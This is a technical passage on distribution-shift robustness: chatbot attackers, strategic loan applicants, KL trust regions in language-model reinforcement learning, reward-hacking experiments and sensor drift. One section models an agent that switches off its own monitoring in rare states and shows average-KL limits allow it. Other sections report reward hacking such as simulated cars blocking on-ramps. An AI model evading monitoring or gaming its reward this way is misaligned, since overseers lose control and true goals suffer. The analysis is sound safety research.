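We have assumed that an attacker can change a request by up to r, but for text it is hard to say what r would be. Edit distance counts the characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Changing "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" to "Is this mushroom unsafe to eat?" takes two insertions and reverses the question. "Can I eat this mushroom?" is many edits away from the first question but means nearly the same thing.

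One can instead use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure the distance between embeddings. Paraphrases are often close together under this distance. But the distance depends on the model that produced the embeddings, and a radius measured this way doesn't correspond to anything that limits an attacker. Two requests with similar embeddings may also get very different answers from the chatbot under test.

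The bigger difficulty is that a chatbot user can usually write anything up to the maximum length. An altered image had to keep its label and look normal to an inspector. A hostile chat request doesn't have to resemble an ordinary one, and the attacker may not have altered an existing request at all. The only firm limit is then the maximum length, which is so large that r is effectively infinite.

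A limit on distance makes more sense when the attacker can't change the text freely. A spammer who alters a message to get past a filter still needs the recipient to understand the offer. Someone who controls one short field in a longer form can change only the characters in that field, so the field's length limits the edit distance. In these cases r corresponds to a real constraint, and order infinity describes well what each attacker can do. For an open chatbot, limiting only the share of hostile requests seems easier to justify, since it doesn't require a distance between texts.

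### Estimating the hostile share

The 0.1% in the example is an illustration. An operator would have to measure the actual share, most simply by reading a random sample of requests. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests include no hostile one, the share is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, assuming that the readers recognize hostile requests.

Counts from an automatic filter can overstate the share of hostile requests when that share is small. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are hostile, and the filter flags 90% of the hostile requests and 1% of the ordinary ones. It then flags 900 hostile requests and 9,990 ordinary ones, so the flagged share is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true share. A published figure for blocked or policy-violating traffic is therefore not an estimate of α unless the operator also publishes the filter's error rates. Such a figure may also count users instead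 of requests, and many users break a policy without trying to make the system fail.

The hostile share α can change, because one person with a script can send thousands of requests. A limit on α is therefore only as reliable as the operator's control over how much each account can send.

With an estimate of α, the operator can avoid Wasserstein balls altogether. Testers write hostile requests and record the share s that succeed, and the failure rate is

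(1 − α) P(D = 0) + αs

In the example, s is 10% only while attackers start from random requests. If they can find out which requests work and send them again, s rises towards 100% and the failure rate rises from 0.01% towards 0.1%, the total variation figure. For a service whose attackers can try repeatedly, 0.1% is the safer number to plan for.

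## Agents that optimize: applicants who pay to change and a policy kept near a reference

When a bank uses a classifier to decide who gets a loan, any applicant may have a reason to change what the classifier measures. The attackers of an online service are a small minority who want it to fail, but few loan applicants wish the bank harm. They want to pass, and they change only if passing is worth more to them than what they give up to make the change.

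*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes classification as a game with two moves. The decision maker publishes a classifier, and each person, having seen it, may change their features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). The decision maker wants to judge people by their original features. In one example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success at school, and parents respond by buying books that go unread.

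For the bank, a failure is a loan to an unqualified applicant. An unqualified applicant's distance to failure D is therefore the ground distance from their features to the nearest features that pass. Qualified applicants cannot cause this kind of failure, so the examples below leave them out.

### How far an applicant will go

Suppose passing is worth 1 to every applicant and moving a distance d costs λdᵖ. An applicant at distance D gains 1 − λDᵖ by moving to the nearest passing point, so the move pays when

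D ≤ λ^(−1/p)

The right-hand side is the applicant's reach, r. In Hardt and colleagues' version the labels are +1 and −1, so an applicant gains 2 by passing and moves when the cost is below 2.

The failure rate is P(D ≤ r), which is the order-infinity result with radius r. The exponent in the cost affects only the reach r, so a quadratic cost is not a reason to choose order 2. For example, a cost of 1/4 per unit of distance and a cost of 1/16 per unit of squared distance both give a reach of 4, so the same applicants move.

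Because every applicant has the same limit on how far they will raise their score, the bank can raise the pass mark by that amount. If the right pass mark is 600 points and applicants will pay for up to 20 more, the bank can publish a mark of 620. The applicants who pass are then those who started at 600 or above. Qualified applicants who started between 600 and 620 have to pay for points that don't make them better borrowers.

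With many features, the best classifier is harder to find. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for separable costs, where each set of features has a price and changing from one set to another costs the difference, as with extra books. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. They tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where a spammer loses income by removing a link. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their model of the costs was wrong.

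### One planner with a fixed amount of effort

Now suppose that one broker prepares all the applications and has a fixed budget of hours shared across them. The broker wants as many approvals as possible, and so spends the hours where they add the most approvals.

Take ten unqualified applicants at distances 1, 2, ..., 10 from passing, as in the worked calculation, with effort proportional to distance. A broker with 10 units of effort moves the nearest four. Ten separate applicants with a reach of 4.5 each do exactly the same, and they also spend 10 units in total. The two cases come apart once the distances change:

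| Distances to passing | Separate applicants, reach 4.5 | One broker, 10 units of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, ..., 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 2, 4, ..., 20 | 20% | 26.7% |
| All at 4 | 100% | 25% |
| All at 5 | 0% | 20% |

When everyone is at distance 4, each applicant acting separately finds the move worthwhile, and together they spend 40 units, while the broker still has only 10. A bank that used this year's total effort as next year's budget could badly underestimate the effort if a new rule put many people just close enough for the move to be worthwhile.

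The two cases differ in whether the total cost of the moves is capped, not in how many people make decisions. In Hardt and colleagues' game, a single player formally chooses the moves for the whole population and maximizes an average payoff. The payoff subtracts the cost of each move, but the total cost has no cap, so the best plan treats each person separately. Similarly, a broker who billed clients by the hour and could always hire more staff would produce the same failure rate as applicants acting separately.

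### The price at which the two agree

The term (1 − λDᵖ)₊ in the dual formula from the worked calculation is an applicant's profit when λ is the price per unit of effort. If the cost of moving, λDᵖ, is less than 1, the applicant moves and earns 1 minus that cost. Otherwise the applicant stays put and earns zero.

The broker could sell the 10 units of effort to the applicants at a single price. At a price of 0.3, the nearest three applicants buy 6 units. At 0.15, the nearest six want 21 units. At any price between 0.2 and 0.25, the nearest four buy exactly 10 units, and they are the same four the broker would have chosen. At order 2, the price is 1/9, and the applicant at distance 3, the input that had to be split, gains nothing by moving.

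Zhang and colleagues prove the general version, which holds for any loss. They replace the limit on total movement with a penalty of λ per unit of movement, and show that under mild technical conditions the problem splits into a separate choice for each input.

In the table above, separate applicants always face a price of about 0.22, while the effort they spend varies. The broker's effort stays at 10 units, while its price is 1/6 in the second row, 1/4 in the third and 1/5 in the last. The choice between a per-input budget and a shared one therefore depends on whether the price of effort or the amount available stays fixed when the system changes.

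### When stakes or costs differ

An applicant for whom passing is worth v has a reach of (v/λ)^(1/p), so applicants with more at stake will move further. The failure rate is the share of applicants whose D is within their reach. An order-infinity ball whose radius is the largest reach still gives a valid bound on this rate, but often a very loose one.

The exponent now matters too. Suppose that 90% of applicants value passing at 1 and the other 10% value it at 100, that λ = 1, and that P(D ≤ t) = 0.01t in both groups.

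| Cost of moving a distance d | The two reaches | Failure rate | Order-infinity bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1 and 100 | 10.9% | 100% |
| d² | 1 and 10 | 1.9% | 10% |

The bank can keep order infinity and remove the slack by measuring each applicant's distance in multiples of that applicant's own reach, so that the radius is 1 for everyone. But to do this, the bank has to know what is at stake for each person.

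Applicants with widely varying stakes can produce the same failure rate as an adversary with a shared budget. If the share of applicants with a reach of t or more is (ε/t)², and everyone is at distance m from passing, the failure rate is (ε/m)², which is exactly the order-2 worst case. The match fails on other populations because an applicant who needs little effort to pass cannot transfer the unused effort to someone else. For example, if the distance D from passing satisfies P(D ≤ t) = t and ε = 0.0001, these applicants produce a failure rate of about 0.02%, while the order-2 ball gives 0.31%.

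When stakes differ between cases, the planner starts with those that bring the most value per unit of effort, which may not be the nearest. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification* (2020) contains such a calculation, a fractional knapsack problem in which cases from different groups have different values.

Real applicants also don't fit the model exactly. *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (2020) points out that they are unlikely to share one cost function or to find their best response. It assumes only that a small change in the classifier causes a limited change in the population. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions whether applicants are fully rational, and *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) studies applicants who imitate their peers. If the bank doesn't know the applicants' cost of changing, it can plan for the worst one in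 a plausible set, as *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) does. For wrongly granted loans, the worst cost is the lowest, because it lets applicants move the farthest.

A finite order can still be useful for the uncertainty that remains after the bank predicts how applicants will respond. *Zeroth-Order Methods for Convex-Concave Minmax Problems* (2021) first moves each applicant to their best response, then draws a Wasserstein ball around the resulting distribution. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) uses a ball to cover the gap between a sample and the full population. In its simulation of credit applicants, who adapt each time the classifier changes, the process settled within 10 rounds.

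### A policy and its reference

The second kind of optimizing agent is a program trained by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The program's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word).

The reward is usually a proxy for what the designers want. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward but produces less of what they want. A common defense is to keep the policy close to a reference policy, such as the model before this training.

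Researchers usually measure the deviation in a state by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. KL compares the probabilities of each action without using a ground distance to account for how similar the actions are. It is therefore not a transport distance, and the results about Wasserstein balls don't apply to it. The two are similar only in that a designer can limit the largest deviation in any state, as order infinity would, or the average over states, as a finite order would.

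Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, used the maximum in their theory and the average in their algorithm. They proved that the new policy's return is at least

L − C · (largest KL in any state), where C = 4Aγ/(1 − γ)²

L estimates the new return from the old policy's experience, A is the largest advantage of any action (how much better or worse it is than the old policy's average), and γ is the discount on future rewards. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, C is 39,600, so even when the largest KL is 0.01, the formula allows a loss of 396. Training by this formula would take tiny steps. A fixed limit on the largest KL would allow larger steps, but constraining the KL at every state was impractical. Schulman and colleagues therefore limited the average KL to 0.01.

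*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) could test a limit on the maximum divergence across states only on cart-pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The policy learned somewhat more slowly there than with a limit on the average divergence, and the paper concluded that the two limits have a similar effect. This is weak evidence for large networks, because the cart-pole policy had six parameters and could hardly change much in one state without changing in others. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that the average limit also bounds how much the return can fall in one update.

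### A large deviation in 0.1% of states

Suppose that an agent could switch off its own monitoring in 0.1% of states, and that the reference policy does so 1% of the time in those states. Here is what a limit of 0.01 allows if the policy is unchanged everywhere else.

| Policy | KL in those states | Average KL | Switches off monitoring there | Rate over all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.001% |
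| Within the maximum limit | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 3.1% | 0.0031% |
| Within the average limit | 4.50 | 0.0045 | 99% | 0.099% |

The last policy almost always switches off its monitoring when it can, yet it uses less than half the limit on the average. Its failure rate is about 32 times the highest rate that the limit on the maximum allows. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use an example of the same form to prove that no limit on the average, however small, bounds the maximum.

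The gap depends on how rare the dangerous states are. If the agent could switch off its monitoring in every state, both limits would allow the same overall rate of 3.1%, because many small changes raise the rate more per unit of KL than a few large ones. In a Wasserstein ball, by contrast, the order can matter even when every input is equally far from failure.

Schulman and colleagues average over states, weighting each one by how often the old policy visits it. A state that the old policy never reaches has no weight, so the average does not limit what the new policy does there. If the new policy also learns to reach that state, the figures in the table understate the danger.

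Many training methods penalize KL instead of capping it. They maximize the reward minus β times the average KL, so β plays the same role as λ did for the applicants. If the reward for a single response is between 0 and 1, deviating from the reference can gain at most 1, so the best policy's KL is at most 1/β on every prompt. The penalty therefore limits the KL on each prompt, as it limited the change for each applicant when stakes were equal. In the example, if switching off the monitoring earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the best policy switches it off 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1 and 22% of the time at β = 0.3. These figures don't depend on how rare the states are. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it will follow this rule only roughly.

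### Limits for language models

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove one guarantee of each kind for a model that writes up to T tokens. If rewards are at most 1 in size, the gain in average reward is at least the estimated gain minus either of these amounts:

- 2T(T − 1)M², where M is the largest total variation between the two policies in any state;
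- 4S, where S is the total variation added up over a response, on average.

For responses of 100 tokens, a change of 0.001 in every state gives 0.02 by the first formula, which uses the maximum change, and 0.4 by the second, which uses the average. A change of 0.98 in one state in a thousand, as in the monitoring example, gives about 19,000 by the first and 0.39 by the second. The first formula therefore gives the better guarantee when changes are small and occur everywhere, and the second is better when they are large and rare. Both guarantees concern average reward, and that reward may be the proxy, so neither rules out a severe failure in a rare state.

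Guarantees based on the maximum KL per token are hard to make useful for long responses. Li, Liu and colleagues consider a response of 4,096 tokens with a maximum KL of 0.0001 per token. The classical bound on the error in the estimated gain is 1,677, and their best bound is 4.1. The largest possible reward is 1, so even the improved bound guarantees nothing in this case.

The most common training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), enforces neither limit exactly. It stops rewarding a change once the probability of the sampled token has risen or fallen by more than a set percentage, often 20%. Qi and colleagues show that this relative change is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. PPO blocks a rise from 0.01% to 1% because the token's probability has grown by a factor of 100, although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. It allows a fall from 99% to 80%, which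 moves 19% of the total, because the relative change is just under 20%.

Newer methods come closer to a true limit. *TROLL* (2025) adjusts the probabilities at every token of a response so that their KL divergence from the old policy stays below a fixed number, which makes a per-state limit workable for language models. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a cap on the weighted average deviation over every prefix of a response, so a large early deviation leaves less room for later ones. Early deviations matter more because every later token depends on them.

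Transport distances can replace KL for comparing two policies' action distributions within a state. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) does this so that replacing a word with a near-synonym counts as a small change, and reports better results than with KL. *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods* (2023) derives exact policy updates for such distances using the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, β. The probability on each action moves to the action with the largest advantage minus β times the distance to it, just as an applicant weighs the gain from a change against its cost. Whether to limit the maximum or the average distance over states is a separate choice, just as the Wasserstein order across images is chosen separately from the norm that measures changes within an image.

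### Experiments on reward hacking

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compared several penalties in five environments where training on the proxy alone leads to reward hacking. In one of them, a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed. The self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving fast but left the other cars waiting.

An action penalty compares what the two policies do in the states that the new policy visits. An occupancy penalty compares how often they reach each state and take each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues measured both with KL and with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large deviations much more. If the new policy does something 100 times as often as the reference, each unit of probability it puts there adds about 4.6 to the KL divergence and 99 to the chi-squared divergence. Moving from KL to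 chi-squared is therefore a little like raising the order of a Wasserstein distance.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
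| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action penalty, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy penalty, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as action | 6.86 |
| Occupancy penalty, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as action | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. The occupancy penalties did better than the action penalties in all four environments where the two differ, and chi-squared beat KL in each comparison of occupancy penalties. The figures somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because each row uses the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, and a designer normally cannot see the true reward.

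In the glucose task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin in each state let patients' blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range, because small changes can add up when actions affect later states. A limit on the largest deviation in any state would probably have missed this too, since no single deviation was large.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the chi-squared occupancy penalty. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy, the gain in true reward is at least

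( G − √((1 − r²)χ²) ) / r

Here G is the gain in proxy reward, and the gains in proxy and true reward are both measured in standard deviations. With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must improve once G exceeds 0.6. The guarantee fails if the policy does things that the reference never does.

How much a policy gains from staying close to a reference depends on how good the reference is. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a small KL limits the change in the probability of a hack, so it stays low only if it started low. An average KL of 0.01 allows the overall hack rate to rise by up to 7 percentage points. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training was already making hacks rarer. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

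Keeping a policy near a reference can also hold back improvement. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The paper's method, tested on a small language model, blocked updates where the reward model was unreliable and reached a higher peak true reward than any KL penalty tested. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically resetting the reference to the current policy worked better than weakening the penalty. With resets, though, the policy's total distance from the original model has no fixed limit.

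In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) train an agent without a distance limit. The agent predicts how learning from each surprising new experience would change its behavior, and rejects the experience if the result would be worse by its current estimate of reward. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, it did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. It needs some initial experience without hacks to learn what normal progress looks like.

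None of these experiments capped the largest deviation in any state, so they don't show whether such a cap prevents hacks that a limit on the average allows. Li, Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit for their effect on training stability. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and discarded any response that broke the limit. Either a maximum KL of 0.05 at any token or an average of 0.001 per token was enough alone to keep training stable. Looser limits, 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average, each failed alone but kept training stable when combined, because the maximum removed responses with a single extreme token and the average removed those that drifted a little at many tokens.

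## Natural drift: a sensor that ages and a population that changes

Many shifts in a system's inputs after launch happen without an adversary. Sensors age, populations change, and a test set is only a sample of the inputs it represents. A Wasserstein ball around the old distribution contains the new one only if its radius is at least the distance between them, and that distance can depend heavily on the order.

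### Two shifts with the same order-1 distance

If a pressure sensor ages until it adds 0.1 to every reading, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new readings is 0.1 at every order. The plan that moves every reading by 0.1 gives this distance. No plan gives a smaller one, because the average reading has risen by 0.1, so the average distance moved must be at least 0.1.

Suppose a population has two groups 10 units apart, and 1% of all cases move from one group to the other. The average distance moved is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, the same as for the sensor. The distance is √(0.01 × 100) = 1 at order 2 and 10 at order infinity, however few cases move.

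To turn these distances into failure rates, suppose that no sensor reading fails at first and that the share of readings within t of a failure threshold is 0.1t, for t up to 2. For the population, suppose that the system fails on everyone in the smaller group, which grows from 5% to 6% of cases, and on nobody in the larger group. The formulas from the worked calculation then give the worst-case failure rates.

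| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor: distance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sensor: worst-case failure rate | 14.1% | 6.7% | 1% |
| Population: distance | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Population: worst-case failure rate | 6% | 6% | 100% |

If the threshold lies above the readings, the ageing sensor causes 1% of them to fail, so order infinity gives the exact answer. Order infinity always gives the tightest bound when a shift has the same distance at every order, because the order-infinity ball is the intersection of the balls of the same radius at all finite orders, as Kuhn and colleagues prove.

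For the changing population, orders 1 and 2 give the exact answer. Order infinity is useless because a radius of 10 lets the whole larger group cross over, although only 1% of cases did.

The right order depends on how evenly the change is spread across the data, and both sensors and populations can change evenly or unevenly. If everyone in a town grows a year older and nobody arrives, leaves or dies, the distribution of ages moves by one year at every order. If one sensor in a hundred breaks and reads 10 too high, a small share of the readings moves far and the rest stay the same, as in the earlier population example. A sensor that reads 1% too high falls in between. With true readings spread evenly from 0 to 100, the distances are 0.5 at order 1, 0.58 at order 2 and 1 at order infinity. These are close enough that order infinity is still a sensible choice.

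### Sampling error when the data fall into groups

A test set differs from the distribution it came from even if nothing drifts. Suppose cases are split evenly between two groups 10 units apart, and all cases within a group are identical. A sample of 100 contains exactly 50 from each group only 8% of the time. Matching any other sample to the distribution requires moving some probability 10 units, so the order-infinity distance is 10, even when the sample is off by a single case.

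| Sample size | Average distance, order 1 | Average distance, order 2 | Samples at distance 10, order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 92.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.58 | 99.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0040 | 0.18 | 99.92% |

More data makes the order-infinity distance larger on average, because a large sample is less likely to hit the exact split.

*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (Panaretos and Zemel, 2018) shows that for any population made up of two separated groups, the average order-p distance between the population and a sample of size n is at least a constant times n^(−1/(2p)). The sample's error in the group shares is typically of size n^(−1/2), and correcting it means moving that much probability at least the width of the gap. The average p-th power of the distance is therefore proportional to n^(−1/2), and taking the p-th root gives the bound. Halving the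 distance takes 4 times as much data at order 1, 16 times at order 2 and about a million times at order 10.

*Distributionally Robust Bottleneck Combinatorial Problems* (2020) adopts order infinity partly on the ground that its statistical performance is similar to that of the finite orders. This is nearly right for data without gaps. In *On the rate of convergence of empirical measures in ∞-transportation distance*, García Trillos and Slepčev (2014) proved that the order-infinity distance between a sample and its source shrinks as the sample grows if the data fill a bounded, connected region and their density stays between two positive limits. If the left half of such a sample has 1% too many cases, shifting every case slightly to the right corrects the surplus. If a gap separates the two halves, some cases have to move all the way across it.

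Gaps in the data also slow convergence at finite orders above 1. *The fast rate of convergence of the smooth adapted Wasserstein distance* (2025) notes that the fast rate of n^(−1/2) requires data that are connected or otherwise regular enough, and gives two separate points as a counterexample. Blurring the data with Gaussian noise fills the gap and restores the fast rate, but the distance is then between the blurred distributions.

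### How dimension slows it down

Here are the rates for both kinds of data, leaving out constants.

| Data | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate points | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) | does not shrink |
| Connected region in 2 dimensions | (log n / n)^(1/2) | (log n / n)^(1/2) | (log n)^(3/4) / n^(1/2) |
| Connected region in d ≥ 3 dimensions | n^(−1/d) | n^(−1/d) | (log n / n)^(1/d) |

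Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved upper bounds for finite orders in every dimension, and later work often relies on these bounds. For data on a line, the order-1 bound that Kim and Kwon quote is again n^(−1/2).

The exponent 1/d comes from counting the balls needed to cover a region. Covering a d-dimensional region with balls of radius r takes about r^(−d) balls, so n sample points leave a good part of the region at least about n^(−1/d) from every one. Halving that distance takes 8 times as much data in three dimensions and about 1,000 times as much in ten.

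Real data often form tight clusters. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) proves that the error for such data follows the two-point rate, n^(−1/(2p)), until n is large, and the slow rate applies only after that. In a sample of moderate size, each cluster acts much like a single point, so most of the error is in each cluster's share of the sample, which is the kind of error that order infinity handles worst.

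If a system is fixed before the test and the test inputs are independent draws, a measured failure rate of 1% on 10,000 inputs has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, whatever the dimension of the inputs, so no Wasserstein ball is needed to allow for sampling error. A ball is more useful when the system was trained or chosen on the same data, because training or selection may have favored a system that happens to do well on that sample.

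Even then, a ball that contains the true distribution may be larger than necessary. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) points out that it may also contain distributions irrelevant to the problem. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) tries to exclude these by dividing the input space into regions and controlling the sampling error region by region.

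### Measured distances and observed failures

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, tested whether systems fail more often when the Wasserstein distance is larger. The systems used conformal prediction to output a range of values, and they failed when the true value fell outside that range. The six datasets covered airfoil noise, traffic speeds on three road networks, and the spread of epidemics in US states and Japanese prefectures.

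They divided each dataset into 3 or 10 subsets, calibrated on all of them together, and tested on random mixtures. The shifts were therefore artificial changes in the shares of real groups. For each test set they measured the order-1 distance between the calibration and test errors, and the coverage gap, the difference between the promised and actual share of true values inside the range. The table gives the rank correlation between distance and gap, where 1 means the two always rise together.

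| Distance measure | Airfoil | PeMSD4 traffic | PeMSD8 traffic | Seattle traffic | US epidemics | Japan epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Total variation | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| KL divergence | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The order-1 distance gave the best ranking on five of the six datasets. This is good evidence that it can serve as a warning sign, but a rank correlation doesn't test whether the predicted failure rate is right. The prediction itself is

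coverage gap ≤ √(2LW₁)

where L is the highest density of the calibration errors. This is the order-1 formula √(2cε) from the worked calculation, with L in place of c. For L = 1 and a distance of 0.02, the bound allows a gap of 20 percentage points. If the distance comes from a uniform drift, which moves every error by 0.02, the gap is at most 2 points.

Computing these errors requires the true values for the new inputs, and anyone who has those can count the failures directly. A forecast has to use the inputs alone, so Xu and colleagues split their bound into a part for changed inputs and a part for a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes. Only the first part can be estimated in advance.

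### When the same inputs get different labels

Most of the accuracy lost to drift may come from changes that the inputs don't reveal. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied shifts between places and years in census, taxi and traffic-accident data. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of settings, and in 87% of these pairs, more than half of the fall came from a changed relationship between a case's features and its outcome.

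A classifier trained to predict high incomes in California was right 81.7% of the time there and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. A change in the relationship between the inputs and income accounted for 89% of the drop. Adding a feature for how well people speak English cut the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. Among the study's natural shifts, changed inputs were prominent only in drift over time. A classifier for public health insurance lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and a change in the relationship between the inputs and coverage accounted for 13% of that loss.

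A ball with an infinite distance between labels, such as the one Le and colleagues use for image classifiers, contains no shift like the California one. Such shifts can be included if a change of label has a finite distance, say 1. If 10% of cases then keep their features but change their label, the distance is 0.1 at order 1, 0.32 at order 2 and 1 at order infinity, the same pattern as for group shares. An order-infinity ball would need a radius of 1 to include this shift, and that radius would let the adversary change every label.

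Robust training did not reliably solve the problem. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations and found that the results of distributionally robust methods depended heavily on their configuration. They recommend collecting some labeled data from the new setting. When the relationship between features and outcomes has changed, this probably helps more than refining the Wasserstein ball.

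### Separate budgets for movement and reweighting

A system may face a uniform drift and a change in group shares at once. Suppose 95% of a machine's readings are normal and spread evenly over the 9.5 units below a failure threshold. The other 5% come from a second mode of operation, 10 units higher, in which the machine always fails. If the sensor drifts up by 0.1 and the second mode's share rises to 6%, the failure rate rises from 5% to about 7%.

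A single Wasserstein ball has to cover both changes, and a radius equal to the sum of the two distances is always large enough.

| Order | Radius | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 38% |
| Infinity | 10.1 | 100% |

Even order 1 does badly here. It was exact for the two groups at the start of this section only because every case that could fail was 10 units from failing. When normal readings extend right up to the threshold, the adversary can replace a few long moves with many short ones, as in the online service.

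Separate budgets avoid this. Let the adversary change how common each reading is, within a chi-squared divergence of τ, and also move every reading by up to ε. If g is P(D ≤ ε), the share of readings within ε of failure, the worst-case failure rate is

g + √( g(1 − g)τ )

up to a maximum of 100%. The square root is the most that reweighting can add, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. In the example ε is 0.1 and g is 6%. Raising the second mode's share from 5% to 6% uses a divergence of 0.0021, and the formula gives 7.1%, almost exactly the true rate. (The Lévy-Prokhorov ball, with a distance limit of 0.1 and a free share of 1%, gives 7%.)

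*Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, 2026) uses two such budgets in finance. A bank that has sold an option trades the underlying shares to offset its risk, and deep hedging trains a neural network to choose the trades. The network learns from past price paths, but future paths may look different, and calm or turbulent periods may become more common.

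For small budgets and any smooth loss, they show that the worst-case average loss is approximately

average loss + Υε + kσ√τ

Υ measures how steeply the loss rises when a path changes, and σ is the standard deviation of the loss across paths. The constant k depends on the divergence and is 1 for chi-squared. Moving the paths therefore harms a network most when it is sensitive to small changes in prices, while reweighting them harms it most when it does well on some paths and badly on others.

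Their theory uses two orders. They assume that the market's distribution moves by at most ϱ per step at order infinity, which describes gradual drift. The ball around the past data has a finite order, and its radius is the accumulated drift plus a term for sampling error. The two-group example suggests why the ball's order is finite, since at order infinity the sampling term might never shrink.

Older paths enlarge the sample but have had longer to go out of date. If the latest 100 paths count equally, the drift part of the order-2 radius is about 58ϱ. With only the latest 25, it is about 15ϱ, but the sampling term is larger.

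They tested the method on simulated prices whose trend and volatility drifted over eight blocks of time. They trained the networks on the first five blocks. The table gives the conditional value-at-risk of the losses in the last block, averaged over five training runs. Lower values are better.

| Training | All past paths count equally | Recent paths count more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.99 | 8.71 |
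| Reweighting only | 8.13 | 7.92 |
| Movement only | 7.81 | 7.77 |
| Both budgets | 7.27 | 7.22 |

With equal weights, reweighting cut the risk by 9.6%, movement cut it by 13.1%, and using both cut it by 19.2%. The average result of the trades was only about 1% worse with both budgets than with ordinary training. The benefit was less consistent in a second test, on paths simulated from models of five real US shares. Using both budgets beat ordinary training in six of ten cases and equaled it in three.

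These results support the training method more than the theoretical guarantee, because Schneider and colleagues chose both budgets by trial on a validation block. They also warn that the guarantee depends only on the movement radius, so adding a reweighting budget does not justify reducing that radius.

Birrell and Shen combine movement and reweighting differently, by limiting their sum, so an adversary who reweights less can move inputs further. That trade-off may fit an attacker with limited resources, but it seems wrong for natural drift, because how fast a sensor ages doesn't depend on how much the mix of cases changes.

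### Drift does not aim at failures

All these rates assume that the shift takes the most harmful form its budget allows. Natural drift is not chosen to cause harm, so the observed failure rate may be far lower. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) makes a similar criticism of distributionally robust optimization in general, and adds that the radius is hard to translate into real-world values.

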